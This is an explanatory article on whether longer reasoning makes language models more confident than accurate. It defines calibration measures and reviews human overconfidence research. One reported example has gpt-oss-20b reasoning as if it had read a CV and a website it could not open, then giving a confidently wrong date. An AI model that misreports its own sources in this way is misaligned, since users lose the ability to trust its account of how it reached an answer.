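# Does extended reasoning inflate a model's confidence faster than it improves its accuracy?

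## What does it mean for confidence to outrun accuracy?

A language model can give a confidence level with its answer, and users often have little else to help them decide whether to trust the answer. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. Since 2024, developers have trained their leading models to write out long reasoning before answering, which usually improves the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this reasoning also raises the models' confidence more than the improvement justifies. Extra information has sometimes had that effect on clinicians and gamblers.

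*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, a scholarly society for artificial intelligence. The model had no internet access, and the prompt told it to answer only if it was sure. At the low effort setting, it wrote a few lines, leaned towards 2012, noted that it was uncertain and replied "I don't know". At the high setting, it wrote far more. It first suggested 2005 with a "maybe", then proposed checking Mylopoulos's CV and the society's website, and continued as if it had read them, though it could open neither. By the end it was "fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that as its answer. The correct year is 1993, which the model had in effect ruled out early in its reasoning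 by writing that the society named its first fellows in 2001.

The extra reasoning in this transcript changed the date and the decision to answer as well as the tone, so the question needs careful wording. The transcript was hand-picked, and a single example proves nothing about models in general.

### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer, before it answers. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. According to *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), these chains differ from ordinary step-by-step answers in that the model tries alternatives, checks its result and backtracks.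 OpenAI tells developers that a chain, which it does not show them, can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

The thinking budget is the limit or effort setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In some experiments it is a true cap. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines it as an upper bound on reasoning tokens and uses four levels of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048. Commercial settings are looser. OpenAI's run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level, and at any level the models spend fewer tokens on simple tasks. Anthropic's *Effort* guide lists five levels for its Claude models and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At the low level, Claude may skip thinking on a simple task, according to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide. For open models without such a setting,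 Zhao and colleagues used a cruder method. They appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue.

These are different treatments, and a result from one may not hold for another. Chain length differs from these because the model partly determines it, and harder questions tend to produce longer chains. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that longer chains went with lower confidence. That correlation alone could mean that reasoning makes a model more cautious, or only that hard questions lead to both longer chains and lower confidence.

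Test-time compute is the broader term for all the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used in training. Developers can use it for one longer chain of reasoning, which a thinking budget controls, or for many separate attempts at the same question, which they then compare. Zhao and colleagues tried the second approach with up to 15 attempts and a majority vote. On the same kind of factual question, GPT-5 mini gave more wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, but fewer when the answer was chosen by majority vote. Some products add another control, such as OpenAI's "pro" mode, which does more work per answer and which users set separately from effort.

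### Four things called confidence

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is correct. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. Researchers can ask for a number like this one or for a choice from a scale, such as the ten bands Yoon and colleagues used, which run from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

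A model also has a confidence that it doesn't state. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can compare the one for "1961" with those for other years. They measure how likely the model is to write certain words, which is not quite the same as how likely a claim is to be true. They also depend on everything already written, so after a chain of thought settles on 1961, the token "1961" is very likely whether or not the reasoning was good. Companies with closed models generally withhold these probabilities for their reasoning models, so Mei and colleagues, like many others, use the number the model states.

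Measuring agreement between repeated attempts requires no such access. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives 1961 in seven of them, its agreement is 70%. The method works on any model but takes ten times as much computation as answering once.

The last kind is the choice to answer or to abstain, either by declining or by saying that one does not know. When a model told to answer only when sure gives an answer, it has in effect passed some confidence threshold, but outsiders cannot see where that threshold lies, and it shifts with the wording of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues tried the instruction given to gpt-oss-20b on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but dropped it for those two models because both declined more than 80% of the questions. An abstention rate therefore reflects how a model responds to an instruction as well as how uncertain it is.

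These four kinds of confidence can change separately. Yoon and colleagues stopped one model's chain of thought at successive points and made it answer each time. The answer, Cleisthenes, was right and never changed, but the model's stated confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. In the Mylopoulos transcripts, the long run ends in near certainty, but the two runs lean towards years seven apart, which would have given anyone who compared them good reason for doubt. So a finding that "confidence" rises with reasoning applies only to the kind the researchers measured.

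### The measures, on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence for each. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | −10 points |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 25% | +55 points |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 0% | +60 points |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here five in ten, or 50%. Mean confidence is 80%. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same questions, so this model's gap is +30 points. A positive gap means the model is overconfident.

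Calibration is the match between confidence and success at each level. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other number. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the stated confidence, Mei and colleagues write

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p.$$

The invented model is far too confident at 80% and 60%. At 90% it is slightly underconfident, since all four of those answers are right.

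Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns these mismatches into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy within bins of similar confidence, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. With one bin for each row of the table, the sum is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.38. The gap is smaller, at 0.30, because the underconfidence at 90% cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Nothing cancels in ECE, so it can never be smaller than the size of the gap. Hiremath and Hiremath report a gap above 0.25 at every budget, but ECEs between 0.015 and 0.104 at the three budgets with reasoning. Under the standard definition those figures cannot all be right, so their paper is more useful for its definitions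 than for its results. ECE also has no sign, so a rise in ECE alone does not show that a model has become more overconfident.

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while a wrong one at 80% contributes 0.64. The ten answers average 0.272. A model that gave the same answers with 50% confidence each time would score 0.25, which is slightly better.

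The first model is still good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, which that comparison doesn't measure. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model's five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The four right answers at 90% have higher confidence than all five wrong ones, which gives 20 points. The right answer at 80% ties with three wrong ones and is higher than the other two, which adds 3.5. The AUROC is 23.5 out of 25, or 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

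So a model can be overconfident by 30 points and still give nearly all its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A user who trusted only its 90% answers would make no mistakes on this set. The model that always said 50% would have a gap of zero and an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would not help a user choose which answers to check. Real models show a milder mismatch between calibration and ranking. On one set of factual questions, Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model EXAONE-Deep was right 45% of the time, with a poor ECE of 0.29 and a respectable AUROC of 0.74.

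AUROC can also mislead. On multiple-choice questions, Yoon and colleagues noticed that some models without long reasoning stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the nearest. Both levels were far too high on the harder sets, but the difference between them was enough to raise the models' AUROC. The clue that an answer might be wrong came from the format of the test.

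### The exact question

Write Conf(B) for a model's mean stated confidence at thinking budget B, and Acc(B) for its accuracy on the same questions. As the budget grows from B₁ to B₂, does mean confidence rise by more than accuracy does? The difference is the drift, which is also the change in the confidence gap:

$$\text{drift} = [\mathrm{Conf}(B_2) - \mathrm{Conf}(B_1)] - [\mathrm{Acc}(B_2) - \mathrm{Acc}(B_1)]$$

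The ten invented answers can serve as the low-budget result, with mean confidence of 80% and accuracy of 50%. If a larger budget raises confidence to 88% and accuracy to 60%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 28, a drift of −2. The model is surer than before and still badly overconfident, but its confidence has not outrun its accuracy. If confidence rises to 88% while accuracy stays at 50%, the drift is +8, and confidence has outrun accuracy.

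A positive drift can improve calibration. If a model starts 10 points underconfident and drifts by +10, its average confidence ends up matching its accuracy. Drift can also be positive because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, and it would be misleading to call that inflation. Studies therefore need to report the change in confidence, the change in accuracy, and the starting gap between them. The Mylopoulos transcripts can't provide a data point because neither contains a numerical confidence estimate and the short one contains no answer to score.

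Whether reasoning models are overconfident is a separate question from whether their overconfidence grows with more reasoning. A model's confidence could exceed its accuracy by 30 points at every reasoning budget without that gap growing. Mei and colleagues measured the size of the gap and found that stated confidence above 85% was common even on wrong answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models with and without reasoning, found that the tendency to overconfidence varies by question set. Reasoning models could also be better calibrated than models without reasoning, as Yoon and colleagues found in 33 of 36 comparisons, and still get worse as the budget grows, as Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. These two results are compatible because only the second comes from varying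 the amount of reasoning.

Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy is a separate question. It sometimes does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy as often rising with the length of the chain and then falling. But drift can be positive while accuracy is still rising, if confidence rises faster. And when a model states nearly the same high confidence on every question, its gap depends almost entirely on its error rate. Mei and colleagues found something close to this across five question sets. The link between higher accuracy and lower ECE was almost perfect for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and weakest, though still strong, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a larger budget helps a model with nearly constant high confidence get more answers right, its calibration will improve even if it has become no better at telling which of its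 answers are wrong.

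## Do people grow more confident than accurate as they learn or think more?

Decades before anyone could set a model's thinking budget, psychologists measured whether people's confidence grows faster than their accuracy. Most of them gave people more information about a question and then asked it again. A few gave people only more time or a reason to reconsider the question. Those few experiments are the closer parallel to a language model that reasons for longer without looking anything up, although the experiments on added information are much better known.

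### More facts about the same case

People usually cite Stuart Oskamp's experiment in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). Oskamp gave 32 judges with varying experience in psychology one person's life story in four chronological instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the person, each with five options, and stated their confidence.

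| Instalments read | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | +7.2 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | +16.2 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | +17.6 points |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | +25.0 points |

From the first instalment to the last, confidence rose by 19.6 points and accuracy by 1.8, a drift of +17.8. By the end, the average judge expected to have about 13 of the 25 questions right but had 7, and random guessing would have given 5. The judges also changed fewer answers at each stage. They may have read the later instalments as support for what they had already chosen, or the later instalments may have been less relevant to the questions.

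These results are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The study had 32 judges but only one case, so the result may reflect something unusual about that case. Oskamp also wrote the wrong options to be seductive, and accuracy never got far above chance. If the file contained little that helped answer the questions, accuracy had to stay flat, and any rise in confidence would widen the gap between the two. The judges still made a mistake, since they could have noticed that the file wasn't helping. But the experiment doesn't show how confidence changes when the extra information is good.

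Predictions about horse races and football games can be checked against results that nobody designed to mislead. Slovic's 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, discussed a study, then in progress, of eight expert handicappers, people who assess horses' chances for betting. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes the design. Each handicapper chose the five variables he would most want from a list of 88, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and then chose the best 10, 20 and 40. He then received disguised data on 40 past races and ranked the top five horses in each race four times, once with each number of variables, giving his confidence from 0 to 100% each time.

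Collins reports the averages in *Additional information*. With five variables, the handicappers picked the winner in 17% of ten-horse races and expected to do so in 19%, so they were almost perfectly calibrated. Accuracy stayed at 17% with ten and with 40 variables, but confidence rose to 24% with ten and above 30% with 40. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from 2 percentage points to more than 13.

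Average accuracy stayed flat, but individual handicappers differed. Slovic calls the curve "somewhat misleading" in the passages of the talk that the blogger Big Al (2020) posted as *Study of Horse Handicappers*, because three of the eight became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident, so improved accuracy may have justified at least part of the increase for two of them.

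Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time and counted how often their rankings changed. Their rankings were less consistent when they had more information, even though their stated confidence rose. Researchers often measure a language model's confidence by how well its repeated answers agree. That measure would have shown the eight handicappers' confidence falling.

Each handicapper started with the five variables he valued most, so the later ones were, by his own judgment, less useful. It isn't very surprising, then, that accuracy levelled off, but it is more surprising that confidence didn't.

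Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found a milder version of this effect in three studies. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). College football experts predicted the winners of games from performance statistics, without knowing which teams were playing. They predicted each game five times, starting with six statistics for each team and receiving six more before each new prediction, up to 30. Accuracy rose from about 63% to 67%, and confidence from about 68% to 79%. Markman treats the accuracy as unchanged, but it rose by about 4 points, so about a third of the 11-point rise in confidence was justified. The remaining drift is +7, less than half of Oskamp's.

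Tsai and colleagues think that the judges failed to allow for their own limits. Thirty statistics contain more information than six, so someone who could combine them properly would have reason to be surer. People can't combine them nearly that well, and their confidence seems to follow how much information they have received more closely than how much they can use.

Extra information can also make people's predictions less accurate. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) ran four experiments on predicting professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half the participants also saw the teams' names. Fans who knew the names were more confident and believed that the names helped them. But the names lowered accuracy, because participants relied less on the statistics and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When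 fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less. Different people saw the two versions, so the fans' extra confidence can't have come from answering the same question several times, as it could have in the other three studies.

### When the extra facts are worth having

In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) expected to find that a little learning would make people overconfident, but they repeatedly failed to find this effect. They gave people a few examples to study and then asked them to classify new ones. In the first experiment, the examples were ten short handwriting samples, five by Americans and five by Europeans. Only one of two groups was told which were which. Fischhoff and Slovic had chosen samples they believed nobody could tell apart, and predicted that the labels would raise confidence without raising accuracy.

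The group with the answers was indeed more confident, at 74.5% against 64.5%, but it was also right more often, at 77.0% against 53.3%. These subjects had learned a task the researchers thought impossible. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which subjects used seven signs to diagnose ulcers as malignant or benign. The researchers were disappointed and moved on to harder material, such as predicting share prices from charts.

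| Task | Accuracy without answers | Accuracy with answers | Gap without answers | Gap with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53.3% | 77.0% | +11.2 | −2.5 |
| Ulcers | 58.5% | 76.3% | +1.4 | −6.1 |
| Share prices | 44.0% | 49.3% | +22.9 | +15.0 |
| Horse racing | 39.1% | 41.5% | +26.0 | +18.8 |
| Children's drawings | 52.3% | 54.1% | +15.4 | +12.6 |
| Children's drawings, with a warning | 45.6% | 57.7% | +17.1 | +5.4 |

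Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that studying solved examples neither increased nor decreased overconfidence. But in all six comparisons, the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for the group that had the answers. The groups were small, between 22 and 47 people, and subjects chose which session to attend, so the difference in any one comparison may not mean much. Still, nothing in the table supports the original prediction. On the tasks that were in fact nearly impossible, people were overconfident with or without the answers. Warning them that the task was very hard (last row) lowered their confidence by only 4 or 5 points. Fischhoff and Slovic's explanation is that even slight familiarity with a task gives people ideas about how to do it, which they don't test.

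*Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* (Peterson and Pitz, 1986) found that people became less overconfident as they received more information. Some subjects gave a range instead of a probability: a low value that the true number had only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had only a 5% chance of exceeding. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the true number 90% of the time. The subjects' ranges were too narrow, as in earlier studies, but with more information their predictions improved and their ranges widened, and both changes reduced their overconfidence. Subjects with little information made more extreme estimates and were more certain of them. Asking for confidence in a chosen answer, as Oskamp and Slovic did, may give a different result from asking for a range.

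By far the largest body of evidence against a general human drift towards overconfidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Forecasters could update their forecasts whenever they liked as news came in. On average they were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. Confidence was 59.0% and accuracy 57.0% in the first month of the first year, compared with 76.4% and 76.1% in the last month of the third year. The questions changed over that period, so following each question towards its closing date gives a better comparison. Confidence and accuracy also rose together as questions neared their closing dates, with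 a small and steady gap between them.

The tournament had several features that help calibration. Forecasters had to give a probability to every possible outcome, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score and showed them their rankings. Some also had an hour of training that warned against overconfidence, but this can't be the main explanation, because people who worked alone without it had a gap of only 4.3 points. The type of information probably matters more. News becomes more decisive as a deadline approaches, and even the passage of time is evidence when the question is whether something will happen by a certain date. A thirtieth variable doesn't give a handicapper such decisive evidence.

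The forecasters did err toward overconfidence at the top of the scale. They were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95% confidence. Very confident forecasts were least accurate when made soon after a question opened, before much information had arrived.

The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence offers an argument, not an experiment, that could reconcile the two sets of results. It argues that accuracy improves little when an analyst gets more detail about factors already taken into account, or facts about things that have no real influence on the outcome, though both make a conclusion look better supported. Accuracy improves when the analyst gets more accurate values for the few factors that matter, or better understands how they fit together. On this account, whether confidence grows faster than accuracy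 depends on the quality of the extra information more than on its amount. This fits the football and horse-racing results as well as the handwriting and forecasting ones.

### Did the researchers pick misleading questions?

Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin have argued that much of the overconfidence seen in laboratory studies comes from the choice of questions. People rely on clues that work in everyday life. For example, someone asked whether Parma or Venice has more inhabitants might know only that Parma has a club in Italy's top football league. Cities with such clubs are usually larger, so Parma is a sensible guess, but Venice is larger.

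Suppose the clue gives the right answer for 80% of all pairs of cities, and a person who uses it is 80% confident. This person is perfectly calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But a researcher who wants interesting questions might choose a set in which half the pairs are exceptions like Parma and Venice. The same person, using the clue with the same confidence, would get only 50% of that set right, leaving a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

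*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) shows that the choice of questions affects whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The paper reports 16 experiments with two-option questions from several domains. On questions that most people got right, people were more confident when they were right, but on questions that most people got wrong, they were consistently more confident when they were wrong. People usually seem able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones because most questions, unless they are hand-picked, favour the right answer.

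This is a serious objection to any claim that people are overconfident by some fixed amount. A 2000 review by Juslin and colleagues put the overconfidence in the earlier literature at about 9 points, and that figure must depend partly on what the researchers asked. The objection also weakens Oskamp's figures, because his questions had tempting wrong options. It is a weaker objection to the growth in overconfidence, since Oskamp's judges answered the same 25 questions at every stage and the handicappers ranked horses in the same 40 races. Misleading questions don't by themselves explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy grew, though they can explain why it was large to begin with.

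They could still have made it grow faster. If each new piece of evidence on a question makes a wrong answer look more plausible, a set full of such questions will produce more drift than a random set. Slovic, and later Tsai and colleagues, used real races and games, where this is less of a worry, and their drifts were smaller than Oskamp's. With so few studies, that might be a coincidence.

### What happened among clinicians?

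Oskamp's result is often taken as a warning to clinicians, and much more evidence about them is now available. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, in which 1,485 clinicians made judgments about mental health or psychological questions and rated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). Miller and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians are better calibrated than people had assumed.

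That conclusion needs care because a correlation, like AUROC, shows whether surer judgments are more often right, not how large the confidence gap is. The correlation of 0.15 is also low. If right and wrong judgments were equally common and confidence followed a bell curve in each group, it would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58, not far above chance. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that clinicians have some sense of which of their judgments to trust, but it doesn't estimate whether they become overconfident as they get more information about a case.

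About half of the variation between the studies was due to real differences rather than chance. For example, confidence matched accuracy least well when clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did. A design with repeated judgments usually adds information each time, which may inflate confidence. But it also makes people answer the same question over and over, which might inflate confidence even without new information.

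### More thought about the same facts

Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *Answering a factual question today increases one's confidence in the same answer*, tested repetition on its own. They asked people 48 general-knowledge questions, such as what to call a group of owls (a parliament). They asked half the questions once and half three times, and never revealed the answers. Later they asked every question again and had people rate their confidence from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 84 people and a delay of two minutes, average confidence was 3.10 for questions asked once and 3.29 for those asked three times. In the second, with 55 people and a delay of two days, it was 2.87 and 3.08. Accuracy stayed at about one in four in both experiments.

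A statistical analysis found that the rise in confidence was accounted for by people repeating their earlier answers, not by their answering faster. They did answer faster with practice, which could have made their answers feel more certain, but they appear instead to have treated their own earlier answer as further evidence that it was right. A 2026 follow-up by Li, Wang and colleagues, which Williams College's *Publications* page lists among Kornell's papers, found that both speed and repetition inflate confidence.

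The effect of repetition is small, about 3% of the length of the scale, so it probably can't explain all of Oskamp's 19.6-point rise in confidence. But some of the rise in his study, and in the racing and football studies, may have come from repetition rather than from the added information.

People in these experiments were asked again, but they weren't told to think harder. Other psychologists have told people to think harder about syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a believable conclusion but is invalid, because the premises don't prove it. In two experiments, participants judged whether each conclusion followed from its premises, first quickly and then after more deliberation, and rated their confidence both times. Deliberation raised their confidence but barely changed their accuracy.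 Participants were also more confident when a conclusion was believable or plainly unbelievable than when it was neutral, although they were no more accurate on believable conclusions than on neutral ones.

This is the nearest human equivalent to a larger thinking budget. The result is more damaging than a lack of improvement on general knowledge questions would be, because a syllogism contains everything needed to solve it. Thinking longer won't tell you what a group of owls is called if you don't know, but it could have helped with the syllogisms and mostly didn't. The psychologists proposed that people decide quickly from surface clues and spend the remaining time justifying the decision.

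Longer thinking can also go with lower confidence. Fiechter and Kornell note in their review of earlier work that people are usually more confident in answers they choose quickly. This doesn't contradict the syllogism experiments, in which the psychologists gave everyone more time on the same problem. In the earlier studies, people decided for themselves how long to take, and hard questions take longer, just as they tend to produce longer chains of thought in models.

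### Reasons for and reasons against

If deliberation mostly produces justifications for an answer, making people look for reasons against it should reduce overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this in *Reasons for Confidence*, using two-option general-knowledge questions. Sixty-eight people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first filled in a table with every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason, then chose an answer and gave the probability that it was correct. They spent about three minutes on each question.

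| | Ordinary answers | After listing all reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Confidence gap | +9.1 points | +2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

In this study, people thought for much longer, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy shrank by 6.3 points. Confidence fell and accuracy rose, though the rise in accuracy was too small to be statistically reliable on its own. The researchers called the calibration among the best they had seen. So people who think for longer don't always become overconfident.

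In a second experiment, 200 people each chose an answer before writing down reasons. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason barely changed the gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 9.8 points before and 9.4 after. Writing an opposing reason significantly improved calibration. It also reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 5.2, but that change was not significant. Koriat and colleagues had expected writing one of each to help, but it had no reliable effect. They noticed that the opposing reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones.

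People found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the opposing group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, though including them did not change the result. In the first experiment, people's confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the rated strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, and 0.00 with that of their first reason for the rejected answer. People largely ignored the opposing evidence they had written down when deciding how sure to be about a particular question, though writing it seems to have lowered their confidence in general.

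Mean confidence went from 72.2% to 71.6% when people wrote a supporting reason, though it should have risen if justification inflates confidence. Koriat and colleagues say that people already think of a supporting reason before they state their confidence, so being told to write one adds nothing. That is plausible, and it fits the syllogism result if people who must answer quickly haven't yet had time to find their justification. But the researchers didn't vary the time available, so this is a guess about how the two findings fit together.

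Discussing a question with other people is another way to think more about it, and here too it matters what people do with the extra time. In *Does interacting with others make you more confident in your judgments?*, Gonzalez summarises three studies, published with Heath in 1995, in which people became more overconfident after interacting with others. They considered several explanations, including that people pick up information from each other. The explanation that fitted best was that people had to explain their choices, and grew more confident by constructing a rationale. This is hard to reconcile with Koriat's supporting group, who also had to produce a reason but became no more confident. Perhaps confidence rises only when people explain themselves to an audience, or give more than one reason.

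Koriat (2015) found that when pairs of people discussed perceptual and general-knowledge questions, their answers became more accurate on questions most individuals had got right and less accurate on questions most had got wrong. Taking the more confident member's answer without discussion had a similar but weaker effect. The choice of questions can therefore affect whether extra deliberation improves accuracy, as well as how overconfident people appear before they deliberate.

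Confidence gained in this way can hurt accuracy. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Julia Minson in which pairs who had worked together gave too little weight to outside estimates. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to them. Not all teams behave this way. In the forecasting tournament, Moore and colleagues put some people in online teams of about 15 and encouraged them to challenge each other's forecasts. They were more accurate than people working alone and, if anything, slightly less overconfident. For those who also received training, the gap was 0.7 points.

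### What should we expect from a language model?

The human studies suggest that the effect of adding information, such as more documents in a prompt, depends on what the information contains. If a model behaves as people do, weak or redundant material should raise its confidence more than its accuracy, perhaps by 7 to 18 points, judging by the racing, football and case-file studies. Decisive material should raise both together. An experiment that varies only the amount of evidence could therefore find either result, depending on which documents the researchers used.

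The effect of added thought is harder to predict. People who thought again about syllogisms became more confident and no more accurate, while people who listed all the reasons for and against became less confident and slightly more accurate. A chain of thought can contain both kinds of thinking. When a model uses its extra tokens to restate and defend an early answer, the syllogism result suggests that its confidence will rise more than its accuracy. When it uses them to consider real alternatives, the gap between confidence and accuracy should shrink. In the example from Yoon and colleagues, the model's stated confidence did fall while it considered Pericles. The effect therefore depends on what the later part of a long chain contains, which a thinking budget doesn't control.

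The comparison between people and models is weakest on accuracy. Extra thought added little to people's accuracy in any of these experiments, but reasoning models often get much better at mathematics when they reason for longer. Their confidence could therefore rise a good deal on such problems without rising faster than their accuracy. The human results are a better guide for questions that can't be answered by thinking, which for a model without internet access are mainly questions about obscure facts. If longer reasoning does raise confidence faster than accuracy, the effect should be easiest to find on those questions.

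Oskamp's judges remembered their earlier answers. A model that answers a question at a low reasoning budget and then at a high one in a fresh run can't see its first answer, so it can't treat that answer as support. But within a single chain, the model can build on every earlier guess. Confidence inflation from repetition should therefore appear as a chain unfolds, and it could be absent from a comparison of first answers from separate short and long runs.

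Gaining information and thinking longer are harder to tell apart when a chain of thought brings in facts. A model may recall something true that it had not used at first, much as Koriat's subjects probably did when they filled in their tables. It may also make something up. gpt-oss-20b wrote about John Mylopoulos's CV as if it had read it. It had not, but the rest of its chain used what it wrote as evidence. The equivalent in Oskamp's study would be a participant inventing a fifth instalment of the case file and growing more confident from reading it.

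## How can the drift be measured?

A model may have good reason to become more confident after longer reasoning. To judge whether its confidence has risen too much, researchers need to know how much a well-calibrated reasoner's confidence would have risen on the same questions.

### What a calibrated reasoner would do

At each thinking budget, a calibrated model's mean confidence over all its answers equals its accuracy. If a larger budget raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 72%, its mean confidence must also rise from 60% to 72% for it to stay calibrated, and the drift is then zero. If its confidence stayed at 60%, the model would have become underconfident.

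A rational reasoner's expected future belief in a claim should equal its present belief. If it knew that more thought would raise that belief, it could raise it now. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this principle. But the principle applies to a fixed claim, whereas a model states its confidence in whichever answer it has chosen, and that answer may change.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a calibrated reasoner gives A a 60% chance. After more thought it will give A either 90% or 10%. Its average belief in A must stay at 60%, so it ends at 90% in five cases out of eight (0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6). In the other three it switches to B, with 90% confidence. Its confidence in its chosen answer therefore always rises from 60% to 90%, and its accuracy over many such questions rises by the same amount. A reasoner can thus predict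 that more thought will make it more confident and still be calibrated.

The principle about fixed claims is still useful where nobody has the right answers. He and colleagues had a second model read a chain of thought and rate, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at the start and at the end. They then fitted a line to the change in belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 \, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

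The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which is zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They found it in most of the settings they tried, and where they could check the answers, higher Martingale Scores went with worse Brier scores. The score can't replace measuring the drift itself, though, because a model that added five points to every belief would have a slope of zero, and errors in rating the starting belief push the slope downwards.

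### The measure, and how many questions it needs

When the right answers are available, researchers can calculate the drift question by question. Let $c$ be the model's stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For question $i$,

$$d_i = (c_i^{\text{high}} - c_i^{\text{low}}) - (y_i^{\text{high}} - y_i^{\text{low}})$$

and the drift is the average of $d_i$ over all the questions. A single $d_i$ means very little. If confidence goes from 70% to 80% and the answer goes from wrong to right, $d_i$ is −0.9. If the answer stays wrong, it is +0.1.

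Here is an invented model at four budgets.

| Budget | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Drift from the budget above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60% | 75% | +15 points | |
| Low | 68% | 80% | +12 points | −3 |
| High | 71% | 86% | +15 points | +3 |
| Highest | 72% | 90% | +18 points | +3 |

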